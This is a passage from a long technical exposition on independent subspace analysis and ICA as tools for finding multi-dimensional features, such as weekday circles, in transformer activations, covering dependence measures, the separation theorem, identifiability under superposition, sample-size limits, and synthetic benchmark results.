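Σ_f Σ_(i,j) cov(f(y_i), f(y_j))²,

where the second sum runs over pairs of components in different blocks and f runs over a small set of functions. They chose cos y and cos 2y. Cosines are bounded, so outliers can't dominate them as they dominate a fourth moment.

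These two functions also detect dependence that the energy correlation misses. For a circle that is active on half of all inputs, a direct calculation gives a correlation of 0.10 between cos y₁ and cos y₂, and of 0.62 between cos 2y₁ and cos 2y₂. The second is higher because cos 2y is always 1 when the circle is inactive, whereas 2y ranges over more than half a turn of the cosine when the circle is active. Any short list of functions will still miss some kinds of dependence.

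Mutual information detects any kind of dependence between two components, but it is hard to estimate. Póczos and colleagues approximate it with kernel canonical correlation, which searches a very large family of functions for the g and h that make g(y_i) and h(y_j) most strongly correlated. The method has to penalize wiggly functions, because otherwise some pair would be perfectly correlated on any finite sample.

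The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is a close relative that adds up squared covariances over the whole family instead of searching for the maximum. To estimate it, we make one n × n table K of how similar each pair of inputs is according to the first variable, and another table L for the second. The estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH)/n²,

where multiplying by H subtracts the row or column averages. If the similarity is a Gaussian function of distance, the exact HSIC is zero only under independence. For 10,000 vectors each table has 100 million entries, which is a lot for each of hundreds of components. Szabó and colleagues likewise found that kernel methods can be more precise than joint decorrelation but only manage smaller problems. A reasonable compromise is to use energies or cosines for all pairs and keep HSIC for step 7.

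Even a perfect measure of pairwise dependence can miss dependence among three or more components. Let y₁ and y₂ be independent fair coin flips with values ±1, and let y₃ = y₁y₂. Any two of the three are independent, so every pairwise measure is zero, but any two determine the third. Under ISA's definition, the three form an irreducible three-dimensional block. Póczos and colleagues point out that this problem is specific to ISA, because making all pairs independent is enough when the data follow the ICA model.

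Step 7 should therefore compare whole blocks instead of single coordinates. HSIC allows this because the distance between two inputs can use several coordinates at once. Testing M blocks takes only M − 1 comparisons because, by a standard identity, the total dependence among them is the dependence between the first block and all the others together, plus that between the second block and all later ones, and so on. But a weak dependence is easy to miss when one side of a comparison has hundreds of coordinates.

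To judge whether an HSIC value is larger than chance would produce, we can compare it with the values we get by repeatedly shuffling the inputs for one of the two blocks. We should use data that wasn't used for the clustering, because the clustering has already picked the grouping with the least dependence in its own sample. Vectors from the same document are not independent samples, so it is safer to take one vector per document. A very large sample will reveal some dependence between almost any two features of real text. If we merged blocks after every significant result, we might end up with a single block, so we should decide whether to merge based on the size of the dependence.

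### The separation theorem

The separation theorem compares what ISA and ICA minimise. The differential entropy of a variable u with density p is H(u) = −E[ln p(u)]. The mutual information between the blocks of y is

I(y¹, …, y^M) = H(y¹) + … + H(y^M) − H(y).

Rotating whitened data leaves H(y) unchanged, so ISA amounts to minimising the sum of the block entropies. ICA treats every coordinate as a block and minimises the sum of the coordinate entropies. The two sums are related by

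sum of block entropies = sum of coordinate entropies − dependence inside the blocks,

where the last term is the mutual information among each block's coordinates, added up over the blocks. The two-step procedure first minimises the coordinate entropies by ICA and then, with the coordinates fixed, picks the grouping with the most dependence inside blocks. Optimising the terms one after the other could go wrong. The rotation with the lowest coordinate entropies might mix the blocks, and no regrouping would repair that.

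Szabó and colleagues rule this out for blocks that satisfy the following condition. Let u₁, …, u_L be the coordinates of one block. For all weights whose squares sum to 1,

H(w₁u₁ + … + w_L u_L) ≥ w₁² H(u₁) + … + w_L² H(u_L).

In words, the entropy along any direction in the block is at least the weighted average of the entropies along the axes.

The inequality always holds for independent variables because it follows from the entropy power inequality, which states that e^(2H(u + v)) ≥ e^(2H(u)) + e^(2H(v)) for independent u and v. Multiplying a variable by w multiplies e^(2H) by w², so the entropy power of the weighted sum is at least Σ w_i² e^(2H(u_i)). The result follows by taking logarithms, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. *Information Theoretic Proofs of Entropy Power Inequalities* (2007) credits this form to Lieb and remarks that all available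 proofs of the entropy power inequality are really proofs of this form. The coordinates inside a block are dependent, so the inequality has to be assumed there.

The proof then needs three steps. Let s be the true coordinates and y = Ws any rotation of them.

1. Write y_i as a sum of one term per block. The term for block m is a direction v_im inside the block, multiplied by a length a_im, and the squared lengths sum to 1. The blocks are independent, so the inequality holds between them: H(y_i) ≥ Σ_m a_im² H(v_im).
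2. Apply the assumed inequality inside each block to H(v_im). Combined with the first step, this gives H(y_i) ≥ Σ_j W_ij² H(s_j).
3. Add up over all i. Each column of an orthogonal matrix has squares that sum to 1, so every H(s_j) ends up with a total weight of 1, and Σ_i H(y_i) ≥ Σ_j H(s_j).

No rotation therefore has a lower ICA cost than the true coordinates. If ICA returns these coordinates, the only remaining step is to group them into blocks, which may have different sizes. The argument also holds for complex numbers, as Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz show in *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*.

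### Which blocks satisfy the condition

Round blocks satisfy the inequality with both sides equal, because their entropy is the same in every direction. Elliptically symmetric blocks, whose density is constant on ellipses or, in higher dimensions, ellipsoids, also satisfy it after whitening, which makes them round.

In two dimensions, much less symmetry is enough. The inequality holds if rotating the density by 90 degrees leaves it unchanged. Perpendicular directions then have equal entropy, so if one direction has the lowest entropy, the direction perpendicular to it does too. We can choose the axes inside a block, so we choose these two. The right-hand side of the inequality is then the lowest entropy of any direction, and the left-hand side can't be smaller. A uniform distribution on a square or a diamond satisfies the condition in this way. For two dimensions, Szabó and colleagues also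 cite a criterion by Takano that covers certain weakly dependent coordinates.

The seven days of the week form a heptagon, which a quarter turn doesn't map onto itself, and they violate the theorem's condition, at least if they form tight clusters. Suppose the circle is always active, the days are equally frequent, and each point has a little Gaussian noise. The entropy along a direction is then close to the entropy of the list of projected values, plus a constant that depends only on the noise. On a line through one day and the center, the other six days coincide in pairs, leaving four distinct values with an entropy of 1.35. In any other direction there are seven values, with an entropy of ln 7, or 1.95. No two of the seven lines through a day and the center are perpendicular, so at least one of our axes must have the higher entropy. For one of these lines that is not an axis, the left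 side of the inequality is then 1.35 and the right side is larger.

The procedure may still work for weekdays, since the condition is sufficient but perhaps far from necessary. Szabó and Lőrincz tried it on 50 two-dimensional blocks shaped like English and Greek letters, which they describe as outside the cases the theorem is known to cover. With 30,000 samples the error was 0.58%, on a scale where 0% is perfect and 100% is the worst possible. Póczos and colleagues describe the extent to which ICA solves ISA as an open issue.

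If the condition holds only approximately, the guarantee is approximate too. If the inequality fails by at most δ_m in block m, which has d_m coordinates, the same three steps show that the ICA objective at the true coordinates is within Σ d_m δ_m of its minimum. *A Quantitative Entropy Power Inequality for Dependent Random Vectors* (2025) derives inequalities of this kind, with a correction term for the dependence. One would still have to work out how large the correction is for a particular feature.

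### Wrong minima

The theorem shows that the true coordinates are among the minima of the ICA cost, but not that every minimum is correct. For example, every rotation has the same cost when the blocks are Gaussian.

We can narrow the gap by asking when the first step of the proof holds with equality. *Comment on the Equality Condition for the I-MMSE Proof* (Dytso, Bustin and colleagues, 2017) states that two independent variables reach equality in the entropy power inequality only if both are Gaussian. A component that mixes two blocks at the global minimum must therefore combine a Gaussian direction in one with a Gaussian direction in the other. If the theorem's condition holds and no block contains a Gaussian direction, every component at the global minimum lies inside a single block. Szabó and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it makes their theorem considerably stronger.

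The guarantee still concerns the global minimum, but a search may stop at a local one. *Mixing and non-mixing local minima of the entropy contrast* proves that local minima that mix the sources can exist if the densities have several well-separated peaks. Activations that form seven tight clusters, one for each weekday, would have such peaks in most directions. *Contrast Functions for Independent Subspace Analysis* (Palmer and Makeig, 2012) gives a more favorable result. It defines sub-Gaussian and super-Gaussian subspaces and extends to ISA an earlier result on when ICA is free of local optima. A precaution that takes little compute is to run ICA from several random starts and check that it finds the same planes.

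FastICA adds another layer of approximation, because a proof about entropies doesn't automatically apply to its log-cosh or kurtosis contrast.

### Features that are exactly zero

The theorem also assumes that the entropies are finite. A feature that is exactly zero on most inputs violates this, because a distribution with positive probability at a single point has differential entropy −∞. If every coordinate has this entropy, comparing the sums is meaningless. *Forward and Reverse Entropy Power Inequalities in Convex Geometry* (2016) describes examples by Bobkov and Chistyakov of how erratic entropy can be in such cases, including a variable with entropy −∞ for which the sum of two independent copies has finite entropy.

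Adding a little Gaussian noise solves the problem if we add it after whitening, with the same variance in every direction. Such noise is independent between perpendicular subspaces, so the blocks stay independent, and round blocks stay round. The theorem then applies unchanged to rare circles. Adding equal noise to the raw activation vectors would not work, because whitening would make the noise uneven and could introduce dependence between blocks. Real activations probably have enough small variation that exact zeros are unusual, but the ideal case shows what the entropy criterion favors.

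Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If a component is zero on a share q of inputs and varies continuously otherwise, its entropy is roughly q ln σ plus a term that stays bounded as σ shrinks. Since ln σ is negative for small σ, ICA, which minimises entropy, favours components that are zero as often as possible. If two independent features are each zero on 99% of inputs, any mixture of them is zero on only 98.01%. For rare features, minimising entropy is therefore close to maximising sparsity, the criterion behind sparse autoencoders.

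Kurtosis provides a guarantee that doesn't involve entropy. The kurtosis formula for the two circles also holds for independent blocks of any shape, with κ_m as the kurtosis of block m in the direction of w_m. If K is the largest absolute kurtosis of any direction inside a single block, the argument for one-dimensional sources shows that no direction has absolute kurtosis above K. If K is above zero, only directions inside a single block reach it. After we remove the direction found, the same argument applies to what remains of the blocks. A search that finds the largest absolute kurtosis in every round therefore never mixes independent blocks, as long as some remaining direction has nonzero kurtosis.

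This argument covers exact zeros, cones and heptagons, and it requires only finite fourth moments. It doesn't cover the version of FastICA that updates all the vectors together, and even the version that updates them one at a time may stop at a local maximum. The argument also assumes that the moments are known exactly. If a feature is active on one input in a thousand, a sample of 10,000 vectors has only about ten active inputs from which to estimate the kurtosis.

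## What independence cannot determine

ICA followed by grouping can recover the blocks only if the distribution of the activation vectors determines them, a property called identifiability. For linear mixtures, the blocks are identifiable except for Gaussian parts. But identifiable blocks are not always the features a researcher is looking for, and under superposition there may be no useful blocks.

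### Irreducible blocks are unique

The general result comes from Theis's *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, which calls Y an independent component of a random vector X if some invertible change of coordinates splits X into Y and a remainder independent of Y. If X has a finite covariance matrix and no Gaussian independent component, it has a decomposition into irreducible blocks that is unique up to the order of the blocks and an invertible linear map inside each. Szabó and colleagues point out that after whitening, the map inside a block can only be a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

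*Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (Gutch and Theis, 2012) shows that the data also determine the block sizes, so nobody has to know them in advance. Earlier uniqueness results assumed that all blocks had the same size. The proof took some years to settle. Theis had room only for a sketch, and *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* still described a general proof as an open question before sketching one.

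Theis's definition of ISA requires only pairwise independence between blocks, but the theorem requires mutual independence. For instance, the three coins with y₃ = y₁y₂ are pairwise independent, but none of them is an independent component.

For whitened data we can follow the argument in a few lines. Let s consist of the true irreducible blocks, and suppose that y = Ws, with W orthogonal, is another decomposition into irreducible blocks. Pick one block of y, call it a, and call the rest of y b. Since s = Wᵀy, each true block is the sum of a part computed from a and a part computed from b, and these two parts are independent. Let U be the subspace that the first part spans and V the subspace that the second part spans. Together they span the whole space of the true block, which leaves three possibilities:

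1. U or V contains only zero. The true block then lies entirely in b or entirely in a.
2. U and V both contain more than zero but have no direction in common. The true block then consists of two smaller independent parts, so it was reducible after all.
3. U and V share a direction. The component along it is then Gaussian and independent of the rest of the block.

The theorem's assumptions exclude the last two, so a is made up of whole true blocks. Since a is irreducible, it contains exactly one of them.

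The third case needs the characteristic function, φ(t) = E[exp(i tᵀs)], which exists for every distribution and determines it. For a sum of independent vectors, the characteristic functions multiply, so their logarithms add. For a Gaussian, the logarithm is a quadratic polynomial, so its second derivatives are constant. Because a and b are independent, the logarithm of the true block's characteristic function must have a constant second derivative in any pair of directions u from U and v from V. If a direction lies in both subspaces, the second derivative is therefore constant when that direction is paired with any direction in the block. Only a Gaussian component that is independent of the rest has this property.

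The logarithm exists only where φ is not zero, which leaves a technical gap. Working close to t = 0 is not enough in general, because two different distributions can have characteristic functions that agree near the origin, as in a classical example Forré describes. Theis, Kawanabe and Müller (2011), in *Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction*, close the gap with an equation that needs no logarithm. A distribution with mean 0 is Gaussian with covariance C exactly when φ∇²φ − ∇φ∇φᵀ + φ²C = 0 everywhere.

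All of this depends on the mixture being linear. If the mixing function can be nonlinear, infinitely many solutions have independent outputs that still mix the true sources, as Zheng and Zhang (2023) note in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*. Identifying the true sources then requires further assumptions, such as that they depend on an observed label.

### The plane but not its axes

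For a weekday circle, the theorem guarantees only that ISA can recover the plane containing the circle, not a particular pair of axes within that plane. In 768 dimensions, whitening leaves 294,528 unknown rotation angles. If all the blocks were planes, ISA would determine all but 384 of these angles, one for the rotation within each plane.

Theis mixed a two-dimensional irreducible source with a one-dimensional one and ran three ordinary ICA algorithms 100 times each. None of them recovered the original mixing matrix in any run, but two found the correct subspaces once he had put the components in the right order.

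Independence doesn't determine whether a feature is a circle or an ellipse. Suppose a network places a cyclic feature on an ellipse three times as long as it is wide. Whitening turns the ellipse into a circle, and a point 45 degrees from the long axis on the circle is only 18 degrees from it on the ellipse. We can recover the ellipse by computing the block's part of the activation vector, A_m y^m, which is the same for every choice of axes inside the block. However, a circle stretched by the mixing matrix would give the same activation vectors as a feature that was an ellipse from the start. Claiming that a feature "is a circle" therefore requires choosing a scale.

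### Gaussian parts

As in ordinary ICA, independent Gaussian directions have no preferred axes. Theis extends his theorem to this case by grouping them all into one part. The data determine this part as a whole, and the non-Gaussian blocks are unique as before. If 100 of 768 whitened dimensions were Gaussian, 4,950 rotation angles within that part would be arbitrary.

Theis and colleagues prove that the split into a Gaussian and a non-Gaussian part is unique if the non-Gaussian part has the smallest possible dimension. Without this condition, we could leave an independent Gaussian direction in the non-Gaussian part, and we could equally well have left a different one there. A direction that is Gaussian on its own can still belong in the non-Gaussian part if it is dependent on other directions there. For example, let y₁ be Gaussian and y₂ = (y₁² − 1)/√2. The two are uncorrelated, but y₂ is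 a function of y₁, so the points lie on a parabola and y₁ belongs in the same block as y₂.

To estimate how many dimensions are non-Gaussian, Theis and colleagues run their algorithm many times on purely Gaussian data of the same total dimension. This shows how large an eigenvalue chance alone produces. They take the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue from these runs as a threshold and count how many eigenvalues of the actual dataset exceed it. On synthetic mixtures, the count was off by one in 1% of runs and correct in the rest. The same precaution would make sense for activation vectors, where some directions may carry only a sum of many small effects.

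A Gaussian part can also hide a feature that the network uses. Suppose that a circular feature is always active, its angle is uniformly distributed, and its strength follows a Rayleigh distribution, like the length of a two-dimensional Gaussian vector. The feature's two coordinates are then independent Gaussians. Later layers could still use the angle, but whether the two coordinates belong together cannot be determined from the distribution. If the feature is usually off, both coordinates are zero at the same time, so the block is no longer Gaussian and its plane becomes identifiable.

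### A cycle of four

The four points that a 45-degree turn splits into two coin flips could also come from a real two-dimensional feature. A model that spaced the four seasons evenly around a circle would produce them if the seasons were equally frequent and every input mentioned one. ISA would return two one-dimensional features, one separating spring and summer from autumn and winter, and the other separating spring and winter from summer and autumn.

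No other evenly spaced cycle splits in this way. If two coordinates are independent and take finitely many values, the possible points form a complete grid. A straight line meets a circle in at most two points, so each row and column of the grid holds at most two points, and the grid has four. Even with four points, the coordinates are independent only if the frequency of spring times that of autumn equals the frequency of summer times that of winter, which real text would satisfy only approximately.

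Now let the seasons feature be active on a share p of inputs and zero otherwise. There are five possible points including zero, and five points can't form a grid with at least two rows and two columns. So the feature is one irreducible block, and the theorem guarantees that the data determine it. The usual procedure still fails to find it. Let θ be the angle between a direction and the line from spring to autumn. The excess kurtosis is

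(2/p)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ) − 3.

At p = 0.01, the kurtosis is 197 along the lines through opposite seasons and 97 halfway between them. For any p below one half, a search for the largest absolute kurtosis therefore picks one component for spring and autumn and another for summer and winter. The two are never active together, and their energy correlation is −p/(2 − p), or about −0.005 at p = 0.01. In a sample of 10,000 vectors, this is smaller than the noise, so the grouping step does not group the components. If the components lay halfway between these lines instead, their energy correlation would be exactly 1.

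It is hard to call this result wrong, because a cycle of four seasons has exactly the same distribution as two line features that never occur together, each with a positive and a negative value. No statistic of the activation vectors can distinguish the two descriptions. To find out whether the network treats the seasons as a cycle, a researcher has to look at what later layers do with them.

### Features that never occur together

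Features that exclude each other are common in text. For example, a word that names one breed of dog doesn't name another. Such features belong to one block under ISA's definition, like the two circles that are never active together.

We can calculate how visible this dependence is. Let each of several features take the values +a and −a equally often, be active on a share p of inputs, and never be active together with another. The product of two energies is then always zero, which gives an energy covariance of −1, the lowest possible value. Each energy has variance 1/p − 1, so

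energy correlation = −1/(1/p − 1) = −p/(1 − p).

The correlation between two features that are never active together is −1 if each is active on half of all inputs, but −0.11 if each is active with probability p = 0.1 and −0.01 at p = 0.01. For rare features, the covariance stays at its minimum, but the correlation almost disappears because such features hardly ever coincide anyway. In 10,000 inputs, two independent features with p = 0.01 would coincide once on average, and in 37% of samples of that size they wouldn't coincide at all. A larger sample is needed to detect that two such features exclude each other. In 100,000 inputs, independent features would coincide ten times on average, so finding no coincidences would be strong evidence of exclusion.

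The mutual information between two mutually exclusive features that are each active on 1% of inputs is about 0.0001 nats. For the two coordinates of a circle that is active on 1% of inputs, it is at least 0.056 nats, over 500 times as much, because the coordinates switch on and off together. A method that merges only strongly dependent components would therefore keep the circle together and keep mutually exclusive features, such as dog breeds, apart. But weak dependence adds up across many features. For fifty mutually exclusive features that are each active on 1% of inputs, the total dependence is about 0.15 nats, which a test that compares whole blocks could easily detect in a large sample.

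Strictly applied, the definition may then merge almost everything. Each position in a text has exactly one current word, so features that identify the word exclude each other and form one block. A text's subject also makes features dependent, but by making them occur together. Suppose 30% of inputs are computer code, and two features occur only in code. Within code, each occurs on 10% of inputs, independently of the other. Over the whole sample, they coincide 3.3 times as often as independent features would, and their energy correlation is 0.07. Under ISA's definition they are dependent, even though their only connection is that both occur in code.

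The theorem guarantees a unique answer, but for real text that answer could be a few enormous blocks. To get small blocks, a researcher has to ignore weak dependence, and the theorem gives no criterion for which dependence is weak enough to ignore.

### Looking only at active inputs

Engels and colleagues define irreducible features in a way that avoids much of this merging. For them a feature is a function that maps some of the inputs to points in a space of one or more dimensions, and the feature is active on exactly those inputs. They look only at the distribution on the active inputs. A feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates fall into two groups that satisfy at least one of these conditions:

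- The feature is separable, meaning that the two groups are independent of each other.
- The feature is a mixture, meaning that its distribution is a sum of two disjoint parts, one of which has fewer dimensions.

Latitude and longitude might be separable on place names. A dog's breed, stored with one direction per breed, is a mixture.

Real features rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so the definition comes with two measures of degree. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two groups over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of active inputs that fit into a thin band. For a direction v and a shift c, an input is in the band if |v·f + c| is less than ε times the root mean square of v·f + c. With ε = 0.1, a direct calculation gives a mixture index of about 0.22 for a continuous circle and 0.9 for ten equally frequent dog breeds. Seven exact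 points on a circle have an index of 2/7, about 0.29, because a line can pass through two of them. For the same reason, the formula for mixtures would make the seven points reducible if taken literally, so the graded version is more sensible.

ISA's definition and this one agree about a weekday circle, but they can disagree in both directions:

| Case | Independent blocks over all inputs | Definition by Engels and colleagues |
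|---|---|---|
| Seven weekdays on a circle, usually off | One block of two dimensions | Irreducible |
| Four seasons on a circle, usually off | One block of two dimensions | Reducible |
| Latitude and longitude, independent on place names, usually off | One block | Reducible |
| Dog breeds, one direction each | One block for all breeds | Reducible |
| Two independent variables, examined only where their sum is positive | Two blocks of one dimension | Irreducible |
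| Two independent uniform variables along directions 60 degrees apart | Two blocks of one dimension | Irreducible |

In the second, third and fourth rows, ISA keeps together what the other definition splits. The seasons depend on each other only through a shared on/off switch, as do the coordinates of places, and this dependence disappears when we look only at active inputs. The other definition splits the breeds because it explicitly allows mixtures to be split.

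The last two rows show the reverse. Suppose two variables are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and we count a feature as active only where their sum is positive. The remaining points fill a triangle. Within it, the variables have a correlation of −0.5, because one can be low only if the other is high. No linear change of coordinates turns a triangle into a rectangle, so the feature looks irreducible. This could happen in practice, because Engels and colleagues ignore inputs where no SAE direction in a cluster is active, and an SAE direction is active only above some threshold.

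The definitions disagree in the final row because they allow different changes of coordinates. Two uniform variables along directions that are not perpendicular fill a rhombus. ISA can separate the variables by stretching the rhombus into a square, but the other definition allows only rotations and shifts. Whitening the active points before testing them would remove this disagreement, but not the one about selection.

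The conditional definition is usually closer to what interpretability researchers mean by a feature. But they have to know where a feature is active before they can test it this way, so the definition is useful for checking candidates that another method supplies. ISA doesn't require this knowledge, so researchers could use it to propose blocks. They could then test each block on the inputs where it is far from zero, to see whether its dimensions depend on each other in any way beyond being active on the same inputs.

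### More features than dimensions

Under superposition, no square matrix can separate the features. A linear readout in 768 dimensions can be perpendicular to at most 767 feature directions in general position. If there are 10,000 features, at least 9,233 affect the readout, including the one we want.

By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, one of the classical results from which Forré traces identifiability theory, two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. For two blocks to be independent, each non-Gaussian feature must therefore affect only one of them, so its direction must lie entirely inside that block's subspace. If a network spreads 10,000 independent features over 768 dimensions without arranging them in this way, the whole activation space is a single irreducible block, and ISA's answer is unique but uninformative.

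If the overlap is confined to a small subspace, ISA can still find that subspace, but we might misread it. For example, three independent line features might have directions that lie in one plane, 120 degrees apart. If each is active on 1% of inputs and takes a positive and a negative value equally often, each has an excess kurtosis of 97. After whitening, the excess kurtosis is 48.5 in every direction in the plane, and any two perpendicular components have an energy correlation of 0.32. A circle that is active on 2.9% of inputs has the same fourth moments, so a method that relies on kurtosis and energy correlation would report a two-dimensional block in both cases. A plot of the points would distinguish them, because it would show three lines through the center in the first case and a ring in the second.

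Overcomplete ICA, which allows more sources than dimensions, may identify the directions of the features even though the blocks are not identifiable. A 1973 theorem by Kagan, Linnik and Rao, for which Forré gives a proof, implies that if all sources are non-Gaussian and no two columns of A are parallel, the distribution of x = As determines the columns up to order and scale, even when A has more columns than rows. For example, the three line features in the plane have fourth moments that are the same in every direction, but their sixth moments are not, and the full distribution determines the three directions.

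In principle, there is also enough information. Activations in 768 dimensions have about 14.6 billion different fourth moments, while each additional feature adds only about 768 unknowns for its direction. But an ordinary sample of activation vectors would be too small to estimate that many moments directly.

We can know the directions without knowing which features are active on a given input. If all three line features in the plane are active with equal positive strength, they cancel out, and the activation vector is the same as when none is active. For k features in d dimensions, the values that fit a given activation vector form a space of k − d dimensions. Forré's strongest theorem identifies the sources even when Gaussian noise is present, but it requires A to have full column rank, which is impossible when k is larger than d. To choose among the possible values, a method needs another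 assumption, such as sparsity, which SAEs rely on.

Engels and colleagues restate the superposition hypothesis for multi-dimensional features. In their version, an activation vector is the sum of many more than d sparse, low-dimensional irreducible features whose subspaces are nearly perpendicular, meaning that the dot product of any unit vector from one subspace with any unit vector from another is at most some small number δ. If this is right, exact blocks do not exist, but a method that tolerates weak dependence could still find some of the planes approximately. It could not find all of them, because ISA returns at most d coordinates in total.

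How badly ISA fails therefore depends on how many features a model has and how much their directions overlap. Neither is known for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

### What a finite sample allows

The uniqueness theorems assume that we know the distribution exactly. When we have only a sample, the search for the right rotation has to start from directions that mix many features, where there may be very little information about which way to rotate.

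Bi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A 1/R Law for Kurtosis Contrast in Balanced Mixtures*, work out how little. Let y be a mixture of R independent sources, with weights w₁, …, w_R whose squares sum to 1, and let κ_max be the largest absolute excess kurtosis of any source. The earlier formula for the kurtosis of a mixture then gives

|kurt(y)| ≤ κ_max (w₁⁴ + … + w_R⁴).

If the weights are equal, their fourth powers sum to 1/R, so the mixture's kurtosis is inversely proportional to the number of sources, R. More data does not change this property of the distribution, but it does reduce the estimation error, which shrinks like σ₀/√n for n samples, where σ₀ depends on the moments of the data. The kurtosis of a balanced mixture is therefore detectable only if R is below some multiple of κ_max√n/σ₀, so doubling the number of sources requires four times as many samples.

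Bi and colleagues simulated sources with an excess kurtosis of 1.5. With 20,000 samples, the measured kurtosis fell approximately as 1.6/R for R up to 50 sources. At R = 50, distinguishing the kurtosis from noise took about 30,000 samples.

We can apply this to activation vectors if we assume for now that they contain 768 independent line features. For a random direction, the fourth powers of the weights sum to about 3/770. If every feature has an excess kurtosis of 1.5, the excess kurtosis along the random direction is 0.006, and it takes about 700,000 vectors to make the standard error of the estimate that small. If every feature is active on 1% of inputs and has an excess kurtosis of 97, the excess kurtosis along the random direction is 0.38, and the standard error for 10,000 vectors is only about 0.05. Rare features are therefore much easier to detect from a random direction, although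 their own directions are harder to estimate precisely because few inputs activate them.

Reducing the number of sources helps. When Bi and colleagues restricted a mixture of 50 sources to the five with the highest kurtosis, the kurtosis of the mixture rose from about 0.03 to 0.43. Choosing which sources to keep requires a rough separation first. They also compared two ICA decompositions of brain scans from 155 people, one with 53 components and one with 100. In the larger decomposition, the most non-Gaussian components stood out less from the rest, as the law predicts, though they caution that changing the number of components also changes the data that ICA works on. For ISA, this is a reason to drop more axes before whitening, but doing so risks dropping the features themselves.

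Searching for many components at once adds another difficulty. Genç, Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Learnability and Competition in High-Dimensional Multi-Component ICA*, study a version of ICA that, after each vector it processes, moves all its estimates a small step and then makes them perpendicular again. They assume a fixed number of non-Gaussian components in a space whose dimension grows without limit, with Gaussian noise in all other directions. In this limit, the overlaps between estimated and true directions follow a closed set of differential equations, so one can predict the whole course of the search.

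The outcome depends on the starting point and the step size. If each estimate starts closest to a different component, the estimates develop almost independently. If two start closest to the same component, they compete for it: one converges to it, and the requirement that they stay perpendicular slowly turns the other toward something else. A component can't be learned if the step size is above a certain value, and the number of recoverable components falls in discrete jumps as the step size increases. Competition lowers the maximum usable step size further.

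When the update uses the cube of each component, the limits on the step size depend on the components' fourth and sixth moments, and larger moments require smaller steps. A Gaussian has a sixth moment of 15, whereas a line feature active on 1% of inputs has one of 10,000, so with a single step size for all features, the rarest should drop out first. Some of the paper's simulations start with an overlap of 0.3 between an estimate and a component, but a random direction in 768 dimensions typically has an overlap of 0.036. The pull of the kurtosis grows with the cube of the overlap, so at the start it would be nearly 600 times weaker than in those simulations.

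Genç and colleagues confirmed their equations in simulations and on satellite-style images of farmland, but their theory covers independent lines, not blocks. Two perpendicular estimates can both fit inside a round two-dimensional block without displacing each other, so competition between estimates may be milder there.

Even with a good rotation, the sample does not determine the block sizes. Theis also uses a threshold to decide which components belong together. In a test with 10,000 samples, he mixed five sources with one, two, two, two and three dimensions. With a threshold of 0.015, his algorithm recovered four of them and split one of the two-dimensional sources into two one-dimensional components. He describes the method as quite sensitive to the choice of threshold.

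## Tests on synthetic mixtures, image patches and small transformers

The most direct way to test ISA is to make independent blocks, mix them, and measure how well an algorithm recovers them. These tests show how accurate the method is on finite samples, but not whether a trained network contains independent blocks. Experiments with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, address that question.

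### Letters and spheres

To score a result, we need a number that ignores the arbitrary axes inside each block. Let A be the true mixing matrix and W the matrix that the algorithm returns, so that B = WA shows how each recovered coordinate depends on the true ones. If there are M blocks of d dimensions each, we can cut B into d × d tiles, one for every pair of a recovered block i and a true block j. Let b_ij be the sum of the absolute values in a tile. The normalized Amari distance, which Szabó and Lőrincz use, is

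r = [Σ_i (Σ_j b_ij / max_j b_ij − 1) + Σ_j (Σ_i b_ij / max_i b_ij − 1)] / (2M(M − 1)).

If every recovered block depends on exactly one true block, each row and column of tiles has only one nonzero tile, and r is 0. If all the tiles are equally large, r is 1, or 100%. When each recovered block has one clear match, r is roughly the average size of the non-matching tiles divided by the average size of the matching ones.

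The measure gives little weight to grouping errors. Suppose ICA has separated 50 planes perfectly, but the grouping step swaps one component of one plane with one component of another. Two of the 50 blocks are now badly wrong, yet r is at most 0.08%.

In the test with 50 letter-shaped blocks mentioned earlier, a random orthogonal matrix mixes the 100 coordinates. The error at 30,000 samples averaged 0.58% over ten runs and varied by only about 0.04 percentage points. If the error is spread evenly, about 0.2% of the squared length of each recovered coordinate comes from the wrong letters. In Szabó and Lőrincz's plot of a run with average error, the recovered letters are intact apart from rotations and reflections, so bad swaps were probably rare.

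Their other test uses three round blocks and varies the number of dimensions. A point in a block has a random direction and a random length, and the length follows a uniform, an exponential or a lognormal distribution, depending on the block. With 30,000 samples, the errors were:

| Dimensions per block | Total dimensions | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 1.40% |
| 40 | 120 | 1.99% |
| 60 | 180 | 2.44% |
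| 80 | 240 | 2.85% |
| 100 | 300 | 3.19% |

The error grows approximately as the square root of the dimension d, but judging from the table, a typical entry of a wrong tile stays near 0.003 at every dimension. The growth seems to come from the entries of a right tile, which shrink as 1/√d because each row of B has length 1. At a given dimension, the error falls as a power of the number of samples over the range Szabó and Lőrincz tried, from 1,000 to 30,000.

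Three blocks are far easier to separate than hundreds, even if their total of 300 dimensions sounds close to the size of a small language model. By the kurtosis formula for independent blocks, a random direction in the 60-dimensional version has an excess kurtosis of about 19, so the search has a strong signal from the start. The letters give a weaker signal. If each has an excess kurtosis of about −1, a random direction has only about −0.04, while the standard error is 0.15 for 1,000 samples and 0.03 for 30,000.

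Both tests are easier than real activations in other ways. The mixing matrix is orthogonal, so no direction has a tiny variance that whitening would inflate. There are exactly as many source coordinates as dimensions, the algorithm knows the block sizes, and no block is inactive most of the time. The letter test has 300 samples per dimension. The same ratio for activation vectors of length 768 would require about 230,000 vectors.

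### Unknown sizes and dependence over time

Póczos and colleagues dropped two of these conveniences. Their simulation with unknown block sizes, mentioned earlier, had ten blocks with 30 dimensions in total: four blocks of two dimensions, three of three, two of four and one of five. The blocks drove a process with 60 observed values at each of 30,000 time steps, and each observation also depended on earlier ones.

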